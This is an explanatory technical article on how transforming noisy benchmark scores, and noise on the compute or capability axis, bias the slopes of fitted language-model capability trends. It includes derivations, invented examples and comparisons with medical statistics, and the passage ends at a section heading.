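# How transforming noisy benchmark scores before regression biases estimated capability trends

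## Benchmark scores, trend lines and where noise enters

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, and a language model's score is usually the share it gets right. To estimate how fast models improve, analysts plot the scores of many models against training compute (the amount of computation used to train each model), release date, or results on other tests. They often convert the scores to another scale, most commonly log-odds, then fit a straight line and take its slope as the trend. Scores contain chance error, and the conversion changes that error too, so the fitted slope can be wrong on average as well as imprecise. Errors in the quantity on the horizontal axis can have a similar effect through a different mechanism.

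In an invented example, five models answer the same 100-question benchmark. Training the smallest model took 10^21 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and each later model took ten times as many as the one before. Each model's true ability is known, unlike in practice.

| Training compute (FLOP) | True accuracy | Log-odds | Right answers, first evaluation | Log-odds | Right answers, second evaluation | Log-odds |
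|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 11.9% | −2 | 9 | −2.31 | 14 | −1.82 |
| 10^22 | 26.9% | −1 | 29 | −0.90 | 25 | −1.10 |
| 10^23 | 50.0% | 0 | 46 | −0.16 | 53 | 0.12 |
| 10^24 | 73.1% | 1 | 75 | 1.10 | 70 | 0.85 |
| 10^25 | 88.1% | 2 | 91 | 2.31 | 86 | 1.82 |
| **Fitted slope** | | **1.00** | | **1.12** | | **0.92** |

*True accuracy*, p, is the share of questions a model would get right on average over repeated draws of questions and answers. *Measured accuracy* is the share it got right in one evaluation of n questions, and it differs from p by chance. The *log-odds*, or logit, of p is the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). It is 0 at 50%, negative below and positive above. It stretches differences near 0 and 1, so going from 50% to 55% adds 0.20, while going from 90% to 95% adds 0.75. The log-odds of true accuracy rise by exactly 1 with each tenfold increase in compute, which gives a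 line with a slope of 1 when they are plotted against the base-10 logarithm of compute. The slopes estimated from the two evaluations are 1.12 and 0.92.

Real analyses transform scores before regression. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) converted the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, to log-odds and regressed them on log compute, controlling for release period and developer. They found that a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds.

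### Why analysts transform scores

Accuracy cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1, so a straight line through raw scores eventually predicts impossible values. The data tend to bend well before that. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) reports that, across models of many sizes, accuracy on two common benchmarks, ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, curved upward at low compute and flattened at high compute. If such an S-shaped curve is logistic, its log-odds form a straight line.

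A second motive comes from older work on training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss tends to follow a power law in compute, which is a constant times compute raised to a fixed negative power, plus a floor that more compute cannot remove. Subtracting the floor and taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line whose slope is that power (*From Approximation to Emergence*, 2026). *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling papers and found that 45 quantified a trend with a power law, though only 28 described how they fitted the curve. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) draws on both motives. It starts from the power law for errors and replaces the logarithm with the log-odds for benchmark results, which have a limit at both ends. Mertens and colleagues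 took their regression from this work. Krajewski and colleagues chose a different curve, in which the negative logarithm of accuracy is a power law in compute, so taking the logarithm again gives a straight line against the logarithm of compute.

A model that picks at random among four options gets 25%, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes, and errors in a benchmark may hold the best possible score below 100%. Analysts therefore often rescale scores first, subtracting the guessing rate and dividing by the gap between that rate and 100%. This is harmless for a strong model but matters a good deal for a weak one: 27 right answers out of 100 become a corrected accuracy of 2.7%, with log-odds of −3.6, and 31 become 8%, with log-odds of −2.4. Four lucky answers thus move the point further than a tenfold increase in compute does in the invented case. A score of 25 or lower has no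 log-odds after the correction. Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curve only to runs at least 5 points above chance, because the lower scores had a larger variance and disturbed the fit.

Scores of exactly 0% or 100% cause the same problem even when guessing plays no role, because their log-odds are infinite. A model with a true accuracy of 2% has a 13% chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions. The usual fix, the *half-count correction*, adds 1/2 to the counts of right and wrong answers before taking log-odds. It turns this model's score of 0 out of 100 into −5.3, while the log-odds of its true accuracy are −3.9.

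### The fitted line

*Ordinary least squares* chooses the line that makes the sum of the squared vertical distances between points and line as small as possible. Its *slope* is the average change in the vertical quantity for one unit of the horizontal one, and it has a formula:

slope = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ and yᵢ are the coordinates of model i, and the bars mark averages over the models. In the invented case, the horizontal positions are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 around their average, so the formula reduces to (−2y₁ − y₂ + y₄ + 2y₅)/10. The middle model's score has no effect on the slope, and the end models' scores have twice the weight of their neighbours'. The end models also have the accuracies nearest 0 and 1, where log-odds magnify errors the most. If the five models' errors are independent, the slope has a standard deviation of about 0.09 across repeated evaluations,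 and the two end models account for nearly 90% of its variance.

### Noise in a single score

The authors of evaluation software have begun to state the basic point outright: *evalci* (2026), which describes a library for comparing models, treats a result as a noisy estimate of a population quantity and not as the quantity itself. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives this a precise form by imagining the questions as a random draw from an unseen and unlimited "super-population" of possible questions. For answers that are either right or wrong, and questions drawn independently, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution. Measured accuracy then has variance

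p(1 − p)/n

and the square root of this is its *standard error*, the typical size of the chance error. With n = 100 and p = 0.5 it is 5 percentage points. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses these numbers to show that a model with 52 right answers out of 100 is not reliably better than one with 50. Benchmarks this small are in real use. COPA, a test of everyday cause and effect, has 100 questions, and *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) puts the standard error of one COPA score at 4.8 points, against at most 2 for each of the other benchmarks in its comparison. In a plain average of nine benchmarks, COPA would have supplied about two thirds of the variance.

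The binomial formula already includes two sources of noise. One is the choice of questions, since a different set might have been easier. The other is the sampling of answers, since a model can get the same question right once and wrong the next time. Miller shows that the variances from these two sources add up to the total. In his example, the chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so a third of the variance comes from the choice of questions and two thirds from the sampling of answers. Asking each question several times reduces only the variance from sampling answers. Wang points out that the variance from the choice of questions does not matter to someone who cares only about this exact set of questions, but most users of a benchmark want to know about the ability behind the score.

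The formula assumes that questions are independent, so it fails when they come in groups, such as several about one passage of text. On the reading test DROP, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after allowing for the groups and 0.44 points when ignoring them.

Other sources lie outside the formula altogether:

- **Prompt wording and the order of answer options.** Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, count both as noise, because a reported score does not normally name them and any reasonable choice could stand in for another. They treat the number of solved examples in the prompt differently. On ARC-Easy, Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points with no examples and trailed it by 16.6 with two. Since papers do report that number, Li and Ni regard the two results as measurements of different things.
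- **The training seed and the order of the training data.** Both are arbitrary choices, and another run of the same recipe yields a somewhat different model. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, trained 20 models of one billion parameters to measure this, varying the seed in ten and the data order in the other ten.
- **The checkpoint**, meaning the moment in training at which developers save the model. Heineman and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC Challenge ranged over 1.7 points within the last 30 checkpoints of training at that size.

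Whether the last two count as error depends on what the analyst wants to know. The training seed's effect is part of a released model's actual capability, so it isn't error when the analyst is assessing only that model. But it is noise in an estimate of the capability that a given amount of compute produces, and adding questions to the benchmark will not reduce it.

### What bias means, and the separate question of scale

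The slopes of 1.12 and 0.92 in the invented case differ from 1, but neither figure demonstrates a bias. They are examples of *scatter*, the variation of an estimate from one evaluation to the next. *Bias* is what remains after averaging over all possible evaluations:

bias = average fitted slope on measured data − slope of the same regression on true values

Adding models to the plot reduces the scatter in the estimated slope, and the reported standard error estimates that scatter. But adding models does not remove a bias that every model's score contributes to, and the standard error does not measure it. A large data set can therefore give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong slope.

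There is no single true slope of log-odds on compute, since the slope depends on which models are included. Among the models of major developers, Mertens and colleagues obtained a slope of 1.10 for the half with less compute and 0.47 for the half with more. The comparison must therefore use "the same regression", with the same models, control variables and transform, and replace only the measured values with true ones.

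Noise bias is separate from the question of whether log-odds are the right scale for capability. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's official answers are wrong, so that the true accuracies of very strong models level off at 95%. Their log-odds level off too, and a line through them understates how much the best models have improved. This error comes from the scale and would remain even with an unlimited number of questions, because a regression on true accuracies has it too. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes a broader objection of this kind. If analysts assume a logistic curve, the rise from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability and the rise from 27% to 88% as three, but those intervals come from the assumption. The dispute is real, but even someone who rejects log-odds as a measure of capability can ask whether noise has shifted a slope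 in log-odds.

### Three points of entry

Noise first enters through the transformed vertical score. Measured accuracy is right on average, so if analysts fitted a line to it directly, with exact horizontal values, its noise would scatter the points without biasing the line. A curved transform makes equal errors in accuracy unequal. At a true accuracy of 90%, an error of five percentage points upward adds 0.75 to the log-odds, while the same error downward subtracts only 0.46. The average transformed measured score therefore differs from the transform of the true score. This gap, called *transform bias*, tilts the fitted line when it differs between one end of the plot and the other. Analysts can avoid transforming each score by using a *binomial likelihood fit*, which finds the curve that makes the observed counts of right and wrong answers most probable.

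Selection can also depend on the scores themselves. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares its data in four ways, one of which keeps only the models that scored higher than every earlier release, called a *running maximum*. A model is more likely to be included when chance has raised its score, so the errors in the remaining scores no longer average to zero.

Noise also enters through the horizontal axis. Release dates are close to exact, but compute figures often are not. For the large proprietary models, Mertens and colleagues relied on outside estimates, which they describe as subject to substantial uncertainty. The axis can also be built from benchmark results, in which case it is called a *capability axis*. Ruan and colleagues built one from the principal components of several benchmarks, which are weighted sums of scores chosen to capture as much of the variation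 between models as possible. The first component alone captured nearly 80%. Independent noise in the horizontal axis shrinks a slope toward zero, an effect known as *attenuation*. The amount of shrinkage depends on *reliability*, written λ, which is the share of a measured quantity's variance across models that reflects real differences. If the log-odds of the five invented models were the horizontal axis, λ would be about 0.97. It would be lower for models closer together in ability.

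The last way noise enters is as *shared noise*, chance error that affects both axes because the analyst computed both from the same questions, answers or run. A lucky evaluation then raises a model's values on both axes, which can raise the slope, whereas attenuation would lower it. Li and Ni measured such a link in a related problem, using two scores of how hard a training image is for an image classifier. When both scores came from the same training run, their errors had a correlation of +0.28.

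## Derivations: what a log or logit transform does to a noisy score and to the slope

Suppose every model's x-value is known exactly, so that any bias in the slope comes from the transform. A short expansion gives the size of that bias for any smooth transform, as long as scores are not close to 0% or 100%.

### The bias of a single transformed score

Write p̂ for measured accuracy and f for the transform. Close to the true accuracy p, a smooth curve looks like a parabola:

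f(p̂) ≈ f(p) + f′(p)(p̂ − p) + ½f″(p)(p̂ − p)²

The first derivative, f′(p), is the steepness of the transform at p. The second derivative, f″(p), is the rate at which the steepness changes. Now average both sides over repeated evaluations. The term with f′ disappears, because errors above and below p balance out. The term with f″ stays, because a squared error is never negative, and the average squared error is the variance of p̂. This leaves the transform bias:

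average of f(p̂) − f(p) ≈ ½f″(p) × variance of p̂

Bakbergenuly, Kulinskaya and Morgenthaler (2016), in *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables*, derive the bias that comes from transforming an estimate of any kind, with medical data in mind. In general, only a linear transform avoids it. Kosmidis (2018), in *Bias in parametric estimation*, gives the familiar example of the usual sample variance, which is unbiased even though its square root is a biased estimate of the standard deviation.

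For log-odds, the second derivative is (2p − 1)/[p(1 − p)]². Multiplying it by half the binomial variance, p(1 − p)/n, gives

transform bias of log-odds ≈ (2p − 1) / (2np(1 − p))

The bias is zero at 50%, negative below and positive above, so measured log-odds lie further from zero, on average, than the true ones.

Some analysts use the logarithm of accuracy instead. Its second derivative is −1/p², which gives a bias of −(1 − p)/(2np). *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) derives the same term for large online experiments, notes that analysts usually assume it is zero, and recommends adding an estimate of it back. For the logarithm of the error rate, 1 − p, right and wrong answers swap roles, so the bias is −p/(2n(1 − p)). Log-odds are the first logarithm minus the second, so subtracting the second bias from the first gives the log-odds formula again.

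The table applies the expansion to these transforms and three others, for a benchmark of 100 questions. The last column compares how much the bias changes from 10% to 90% accuracy with the true distance between those two accuracies on the transformed scale.

| Transform | Transform bias | At p = 0.1 | At p = 0.9 | Effect on a slope between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | (2p − 1)/(2np(1 − p)) | −0.044 | +0.044 | 2.0% steeper |
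| Log accuracy, ln p | −(1 − p)/(2np) | −0.045 | −0.001 | 2.0% steeper |
| Log error, ln(1 − p) | −p/(2n(1 − p)) | −0.001 | −0.045 | 2.0% steeper |
| Log of the negative log, ln(−ln p) | −(1 − p)(1 + ln p)/(2np(ln p)²) | +0.011 | −0.045 | 1.8% steeper |
| Probit, z | zp(1 − p)/(2nφ(z)²) | −0.019 | +0.019 | 1.5% steeper |
| Arcsine, 2 arcsin √p | (2p − 1)/(4n√(p(1 − p))) | −0.007 | +0.007 | 0.7% steeper |

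The transform for Krajewski and colleagues' curve is the log of the negative log of accuracy, which falls as accuracy rises. The *probit* of p is the point z on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area to its left, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at that point. The probit resembles log-odds but stretches scores near 0 and 1 less. Statisticians use the *arcsine* transform because it gives measured scores a variance of about 1/n at every accuracy. It also has the least curvature, so its bias is the smallest, but it does not turn a logistic curve into a straight line.

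These figures are approximations. At p = 0.1, the formula gives an average log-odds error of −0.044, while summing over every possible count of right answers except zero, which has a probability of about 1 in 38,000, gives −0.049. The formula gets less accurate as the expected number of right or wrong answers falls, because the parabola then has to approximate a much larger part of the curve.

The expansion holds even when questions aren't independent. Miller's standard error for the reading test DROP was about three times as large once he accounted for groups of questions. That makes the variance, and therefore the transform bias, about nine times as large.

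Bakbergenuly and colleagues consider the case where every pair of answers has the same correlation, ρ. The variance and the transform bias are then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times their binomial values. As n grows, the bias for log-odds approaches (2p − 1)ρ/(2p(1 − p)) instead of zero. Anything that makes all of a model's answers more likely or less likely to be correct creates such a correlation, and prompt wording is an obvious candidate. For a model with a true accuracy of 10%, a ρ of 0.01 means that its accuracy has a standard deviation of 3 percentage points across prompts. On 1,000 questions, the bias is then −0.049, about eleven times its value for independent answers, and with unlimited questions it would still be −0.044.

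Bakbergenuly and colleagues checked their formula at a true probability of 0.1, using 10,000 simulated samples per setting and three ways of generating correlated answers. The formula worked for two of these methods when ρ was small but did badly for the third. So when answers are correlated, the variance alone does not determine the size of the bias.

### The half-count correction

If X is the number of right answers, adding 1/2 to both counts turns the measured share X/n into (X + ½)/(n + 1). The average of this corrected share is not p. It differs from p by (1 − 2p)/(2(n + 1)), a small pull toward 50%. Since log-odds have steepness 1/(p(1 − p)), the pull moves the average log-odds by

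(1 − 2p) / (2(n + 1)p(1 − p))

This is the transform bias with its sign reversed and n + 1 in place of n. The two terms nearly cancel, leaving a remainder that shrinks as 1/n².

*On iterative adjustment of responses for the reduction of bias* (Kosmidis, 2009) traces the correction to Haldane in 1955 and Anscombe in 1956. Much of the early work was for bioassay, in which researchers give groups of animals increasing doses of a substance and count how many respond. Like benchmark trends, bioassay plots show a count of successes out of n at each position along a logarithmic axis. *On the Bias of Various Estimators of the Logit and Its Variance* (Gart and Zweifel, 1967) compared the small-sample bias of several competing modifications of the log-odds.

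The correction works even when a model gets only a few answers right. A model with a true accuracy of 10% on 30 questions gets three right on average, and its average corrected log-odds, computed by summing over all possible counts, is within 0.001 of the true value. For a weak model on a long benchmark, the average is about 0.03 too high when the expected number of right answers is two and 0.17 too high when it is one, and the correction fails badly when that number is below one.

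Adding ½ also helps with the logarithm of accuracy. *Bias correction in multiple-systems estimation* (2023), which concerns counts of people on overlapping lists, cites Plackett's 1981 result that, if a count follows a Poisson distribution, log(count + ½) estimates the log of its mean more accurately than log(count) does. For benchmark scores, the same expansion shows that log((X + ½)/(n + 1)) still has a bias of −1/(2n). This bias is the same for every model that answers the same number of questions, so it lowers the whole line without changing its slope.

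Even when counts are large, the correction cancels only as much bias as binomial noise would cause, so it leaves nearly all of the extra bias from correlated answers. *Beta‐binomial model for meta‐analysis of odds ratios* makes this point for the difference between two log-odds, which amounts to a slope through two points. The biases in the two log-odds cancel if the probabilities are equal, but otherwise part of the bias remains however large the samples are, and adding 1/2 does not remove it.

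### From the points to the slope

The least-squares slope is a weighted sum of the vertical values, so the biases of the points carry over to it by the same formula. With b(pᵢ) for the transform bias of model i,

slope bias = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)b(pᵢ) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

The bias in the fitted slope is the slope of a line fitted through the biases of the individual points. If every point is too high by the same amount, the fitted slope is still right. It is biased only if the points' biases tend to rise or fall from one end of the plot to the other.

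A second form of the equation makes the direction easier to see. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proves in an appendix that the least-squares slope through points on a smooth curve is a weighted average of the curve's derivative, a result that he calls standard. The weight at horizontal position u is

K(u) = Σ(xᵢ − x̄) / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²

where the upper sum includes only points to the right of u. The weights are never negative and they add up to 1. For five evenly spaced models, each of the two middle gaps has a weight of 0.3 and each of the two outer gaps 0.2. If the bias curve rises everywhere between the first model and the last, the slope bias must therefore be positive, whatever the spacing of the models.

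For log-odds, the curve does rise everywhere. With θ for the true log-odds, the transform bias simplifies to

b = (e^θ − e^−θ) / (2n)

and it grows, for each unit of θ, by

(1/(2p(1 − p)) − 1) / n

This quantity is 1/n at an accuracy of 50%, 4.6/n at 90% and 24.5/n at 98%. If the true log-odds lie on a straight line, its average, weighted by K, is the fraction by which the estimated slope is too steep. For log accuracy, the corresponding fraction is the average of 1/(2np), where np is the expected number of right answers. So as long as the expansion holds, slopes estimated from raw scores are too steep on both scales, even if all the models are below 50% or all are above it.

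Suppose five models have true accuracies of 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, which are evenly spaced in log-odds, and each answers n = 100 questions. The bias grows by an average of 1.21/n per unit of log-odds in the two inner gaps and 2.83/n in the two outer ones. The regression gives the inner pair a weight of 0.6 and the outer pair 0.4, so the slope comes out 1.9% too steep. An exact calculation from the probabilities of each score gives 2.0%, which the half-count correction reduces to less than 0.1%. Five models are too few to detect this bias, because chance alone moves the slope by about 9% from one evaluation to the next. For the five invented models in the previous section, the bias is slightly smaller, at 1.7%.

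The scatter shrinks with the square root of the number of models. For models spread over the five accuracies from 10% to 90%, it falls to the size of the bias at about 100 models. Bakbergenuly and colleagues conclude from this effect that, in pooled medical studies, the number of studies must generally grow more slowly than the square root of the total sample size, or confidence intervals will narrow around the wrong value. For benchmarks, this means the number of models should stay well below the number of questions each one answers. This limit matters most when many models are scored on a small benchmark.

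### Unequal variances and weighted fits

The expansion also gives the variance of a transformed score, which is the variance of p̂ multiplied by the square of the steepness. For log-odds this is

1 / (np(1 − p))

On 100 questions, the standard deviation of the log-odds is 0.20 at an accuracy of 50%, 0.33 at 10% and 0.71 at 2%. An ordinary least-squares fit gives a weak model's point the same weight as a middling model's, even though the weak model's is much less certain. Li and colleagues found a similar practice to be very common in research on scaling laws, where analysts take logarithms of a power law and fit a straight line. They advise against it because the logarithm exaggerates the effect of errors at small values.

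Unequal variances alone do not bias an unweighted slope, which would be right on average if every point were. But the usual formula for the slope's standard error assumes equal variances, so it gives the wrong value. For the five models with accuracies from 10% to 90%, that value is about a fifth too small.

The textbook remedy is a weighted fit, which weights each model by np(1 − p), the inverse of the variance of its log-odds. For these five models, the ideal weights would reduce the slope's standard deviation by only about 4%. Because p is unknown, analysts compute the weights from p̂. When a weak model gets a lucky score, its log-odds and its weight are both too high, and when it gets an unlucky score, both are too low. Lucky scores therefore count for more among weak models, which raises the lower end of the line. Among strong models, unlucky scores count for more, which lowers the upper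 end.

The same kind of expansion shows that, with many models, the correlation between weight and error shifts the average log-odds at each accuracy by (1 − 2p)/(np(1 − p)). This shift is twice the transform bias and has the opposite sign, so a weighted fit to raw log-odds is too flat. With many models spread evenly over the five accuracies, its slope is 1.7% too low, and adding 1/2 to both counts makes it 3.5% too low. Subtracting 1/2 from both counts would cancel the leading bias.

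Cox suggested this subtraction for weighted log-odds regression in 1970, but the best constant depends on the number of points. With two points, the line passes through both whatever their weights, so adding 1/2 is right. According to Kosmidis, Hitchcock proposed in 1962 adding 1/4 for three points and nothing for more than three. Gart, Pettigrew and Thomas (1985), in *The Effect of Bias, Variance-Estimation, Skewness and Kurtosis of the Empirical Logit*, concluded from expansions and exact computation that neither adding nor subtracting 1/2 reduces the bias in every case. The half-count correction therefore suits the unweighted fits for which this section derived it, but may not suit weighted ones.

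A binomial likelihood fit does not require choosing a constant, but its slope can also be slightly too steep when there are few questions. In Kosmidis's exact calculation for five points with 16 trials each and a true slope of 1.5, the average fitted slope was 1.61.

### Scores of zero

None of these results holds when a model is likely to get every question wrong. Suppose many models each answer 30 questions. Half have a true accuracy of 2% and share one value of the predictor, and the other half have a true accuracy of 50% and share another. The fitted slope is then proportional to the difference between the two groups' average measured log-odds. The stronger group's true log-odds are 0, and its measured log-odds also average 0 by symmetry, so any bias in the slope comes from the weaker group, whose true log-odds are −3.89.

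A model in the weaker group gets 0.6 questions right on average, and it gets none right in 55% of evaluations. The log-odds of a zero score are minus infinity, so the analyst has to choose how to handle it. The table gives the exact average for five options.

| What the analyst does with a score of 0 | Average log-odds of the weaker group | Slope compared with the true one |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the model | −3.15 | 19% too flat |
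| Adds 1/2 to both counts, for every model | −3.52 | 10% too flat |
| Adds 1/2 to both counts, only for scores of 0% or 100% | −3.67 | 6% too flat |
| Raises the score to 1% | −3.94 | 1% too steep |
| Raises the score to 0.1% | −5.20 | 34% too steep |

The expansion is useless here. It predicts a transform bias of −0.82 for the weaker group and a slope 21% too steep, but three of the five treatments make the slope too flat.

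Dropping the zeros is the most harmful of those three because it selects models by luck. The remaining models all got at least one answer right, and their average measured accuracy is 4.4%, more than twice the true value. Statisticians have long argued about the equivalent choice for two-way tables. *Bias of Odds Ratio Estimate in Fisher's Exact Test* recounts that Becker separated the "unconditional" set of all tables from the "conditional" set without zeros, and that he and Jewell disagreed over how to correct an odds ratio for bias. An average over the conditional set describes only models that happened to score above zero, and few people who plot capability trends want that average. Removing all scores below some threshold has a similar effect on models near it.

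The half-count correction fails for a different reason. On 30 questions, the lowest value it can produce is ln(0.5/30.5), or −4.11, which is only slightly below the true value of −3.89. A single right answer gives −2.98, so the errors below the true value are too small to offset the errors above it. For a model with a true accuracy below about 1.6%, even the lowest possible value is too high.

Analysts sometimes apply the correction only where the transform would otherwise be infinite. *Meta-analysis with zero-event studies* lists a rule of this kind among the standard methods for pooling medical trials in which nobody had the outcome. *Continuity corrections with Mantel–Haenszel estimators in Cochrane reviews* (Ades, Caldwell and colleagues, 2025) discusses an audit by Tsujimoto and colleagues of meta-analyses that included trials with zero counts. In most of these, the reviewers' software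 added 0.5 by default to every cell of a table with a zero in it, although their pooling method did not require this. The addition biases estimates toward no effect, and in about 30% of cases the odds ratio was off by 25% or more. A benchmark trend is also a comparison of odds, so the flattening in the table has the same cause.

Raising zeros to a fixed small value, known as *clipping*, can bias the slope in either direction. A floor of 1% gives nearly the right slope in this example, but only because it happens to suit a true accuracy of 2% on 30 questions. With the same scores, a floor of 0.1% gives a slope 65% larger than the slope without the zeros.

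By symmetry, the same applies to strong models with perfect scores. When every model is likely to get at least a few questions right and a few wrong, raw log-odds make an unweighted slope slightly too steep. If many models score 0% or 100%, the slope may be far too flat or far too steep, depending on how the analyst handles those scores.

### Correcting for guesses

Weak models end up near 0% again once analysts correct a multiple-choice test for guesses. With c for the guessing rate, the corrected accuracy is

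q = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The subtraction does not change the variance, and the division multiplies it by 1/(1 − c)². In terms of q, the variance of the corrected score is

q(1 − q)/n × (1 + c/((1 − c)q))

The first part is the variance that a binomial score with accuracy q would have. The part in brackets is the factor by which guessing multiplies that variance. With four options and a corrected accuracy of 10%, the factor is 1 + 1/(3 × 0.1), or about 4.3. It is nearly 18 at a corrected accuracy of 2%, 1.7 at 50% and 1.4 at 90%. With ten options, the factor at 10% is 2.1.

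The correction for guessing is linear and adds no bias itself. But the transform bias in the log-odds of the corrected score is proportional to that score's variance, so it grows by the same factor as the variance. On 100 four-option questions, the bias is −0.19 at a corrected accuracy of 10%, compared with −0.044 at an accuracy of 10% when there is no guessing. The factor is largest for weak models, so the bias also becomes lopsided. If the five accuracies from 10% to 90% are corrected scores, the slope is 5% too steep according to the expansion, compared with 2% when there is no guessing. The full problem is larger, because the weakest model scores at or below the guessing rate in roughly 7% of evaluations, and the analyst then has to drop or clip its score.

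Adding 1/2 to the raw counts before subtracting the guessing rate hardly helps. For the model with a corrected accuracy of 10%, it cancels only about 13% of the bias. For a model with a raw accuracy between 50% and 62.5%, it moves the log-odds in the wrong direction. It lowers the raw score because that score is above 50%, but the log-odds need to be raised because the corrected accuracy is below 50%. No single constant removes the bias at every accuracy, because the constant needed depends on q.

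### Questions of unequal difficulty

A trend in log-odds can also flatten without noise, because benchmark accuracy is an average over questions and the log-odds of an average are not the average of the log-odds.

Suppose that half the questions on a benchmark are easy and half are hard. A model has log-odds of +2 on each easy question and −2 on each hard one, which means accuracies of 88% and 12%. Its overall accuracy is 50%, with log-odds of 0. A better model has log-odds that are higher by 1 on every question, giving accuracies of 95% and 27%. Its overall accuracy is 61%, with log-odds of 0.45, so the overall gain is less than half the gain on each question. This is because accuracy on the easy questions had little room to rise, and the better model still gets most of the hard ones wrong.

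Medical statisticians know the same effect from clinical trials. Patients differ in their risk, and if a logistic regression leaves out the factors behind those differences, the estimated effect of a treatment shrinks toward zero even when patients are assigned at random. Matthews and Badi (2014), in *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials*, derive a formula for the shrinkage when the omitted factors follow a normal distribution. Applied to a benchmark, it says that if question difficulties, measured in log-odds, are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

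slope in the log-odds of average accuracy ≈ question-level slope / √(1 + 0.35σ²)

The 0.35 comes from approximating the logistic curve with a normal CDF. The slope shrinks to 86% of its question-level value when σ = 1, 65% when σ = 2 and 49% when σ = 3.

Matthews and Badi tested the formula on simulated samples of two million. In one set, the true coefficient was 0.5. When the omitted factors had a combined standard deviation of about 0.87, the regression returned 0.433 and the formula gave 0.446. When it was about 3.5, the regression returned 0.206 and the formula gave 0.220. So the approximation slightly understates the shrinkage when outcomes are near 50%. With probits, the corresponding formula is exact, and the factor is 1/√(1 + σ²).

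The shrinkage is weaker at extreme accuracies. When Matthews and Badi moved the typical outcome away from 50%, the first of these estimates rose from 0.433 to 0.455 and then to 0.488, close to the true 0.5. In the example with easy and hard questions, a model with log-odds of +6 on the easy questions and +2 on the hard ones has an overall accuracy of 94%, and a further gain of 1 on every question raises its overall log-odds by 0.96. The log-odds of average accuracy can therefore follow a curve even if every question's log-odds follow a straight line. An analyst might mistake the steeper trend near 100% for an acceleration.

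The true accuracies already contain this shrinkage, so it is not noise bias. Adding more questions of the same kind only makes the estimate of the smaller slope more precise. The slope describes progress in the log-odds of the benchmark average rather than the log-odds of a typical question. This distinction matters when analysts compare benchmarks. If models improve equally fast on the individual questions of two benchmarks, one with σ = 1 and the other with σ = 3, the slope on the first will be about 1.75 times as large.

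## Derivations: noise in the compute or capability axis, separate and shared

Errors in a compute estimate or a capability axis bias the slope even when the scores aren't transformed. The same formula gives the size of this bias whether the errors on the two axes are unrelated or come from the same questions, answers or run.

### The slope as a weighted average

Write X for a model's true horizontal value and Y for its true vertical value, and suppose that Y = α + βX plus some scatter unrelated to X. The analyst sees only the measured values

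x = X + u and y = Y + v

where u and v are errors. With many models, the least-squares slope approaches the covariance of x and y (the average product of their deviations from their means) divided by the variance of x. If the errors are unrelated to the true values, this becomes

slope → (β × variance of X + covariance of u and v) / (variance of X + variance of u)

Kelly (2007), in *Some Aspects of Measurement Error in Linear Regression of Astronomical Data*, gives this expression for astronomers, who also have noise on both axes. Two ratios simplify it. Reliability, λ, is the variance of X divided by the variance of x. The other ratio, γ, is the covariance of u and v divided by the variance of u, which is the slope that a regression of the vertical errors on the horizontal errors would give. Then

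slope → λβ + (1 − λ)γ

The fitted slope is a weighted average of β, the slope among real differences, and γ, the slope among errors. The weight on β is the axis's reliability, λ, so a less reliable axis gives the errors more weight. The bias is (1 − λ)(γ − β).

When the errors on the two axes are unrelated, γ is 0 and the slope shrinks to λβ, an effect called attenuation. Horizontal errors spread the points sideways but not vertically, so the same rise extends over a longer horizontal distance. *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II* (Ting, 2026) gives typical sizes for this effect. The slope loses 1% if the standard deviation of the noise is a tenth of that of the true values, 10% if it is a third, and half if the two are equal. The loss depends only on this ratio, not on the number of models.

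Noise in the horizontal variable changes the slope of a regression line. Clinicians call this regression to the mean, epidemiologists call it regression dilution and psychologists call it attenuation. Fontanari and Santos (2026) show in *The Same Problem by Different Names* that these are the same effect, and that the intercept also changes because the line pivots around the point of averages. An unusually high measured score is usually partly due to luck, so a model with such a score tends to perform closer to average on other tests than the score suggests.

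The flatter slope, λβ, is the right one for predicting a new model's result on another test from its noisy score alone, provided that the model resembles those in the regression. Estimating how much the outcome changes with capability itself requires β.

Shared noise pulls the fitted slope toward γ, whereas separate noise pulls it toward zero. Suppose λ is 0.8 and γ is 1. If β is 0.5, the fitted slope is 0.6 with shared noise and 0.4 with separate noise. If β is 2, the fitted slope is 1.8 with shared noise, which is still too flat but closer to the truth than the 1.6 with separate noise. Kelly concludes that errors correlated in the same direction as the true values spuriously increase the observed correlation, but his equations give an increase only if the shared part is large enough. A positive slope is inflated only if γ exceeds β.

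Errors can also be partly shared. If they have the same variance on both axes, γ is the correlation between them. Li and Ni measured a correlation of +0.28 for two scores from the same training run. With equal variances, that would give a slope of 0.06 when β is 0 and λ is 0.8.

### Which assumptions a transform breaks

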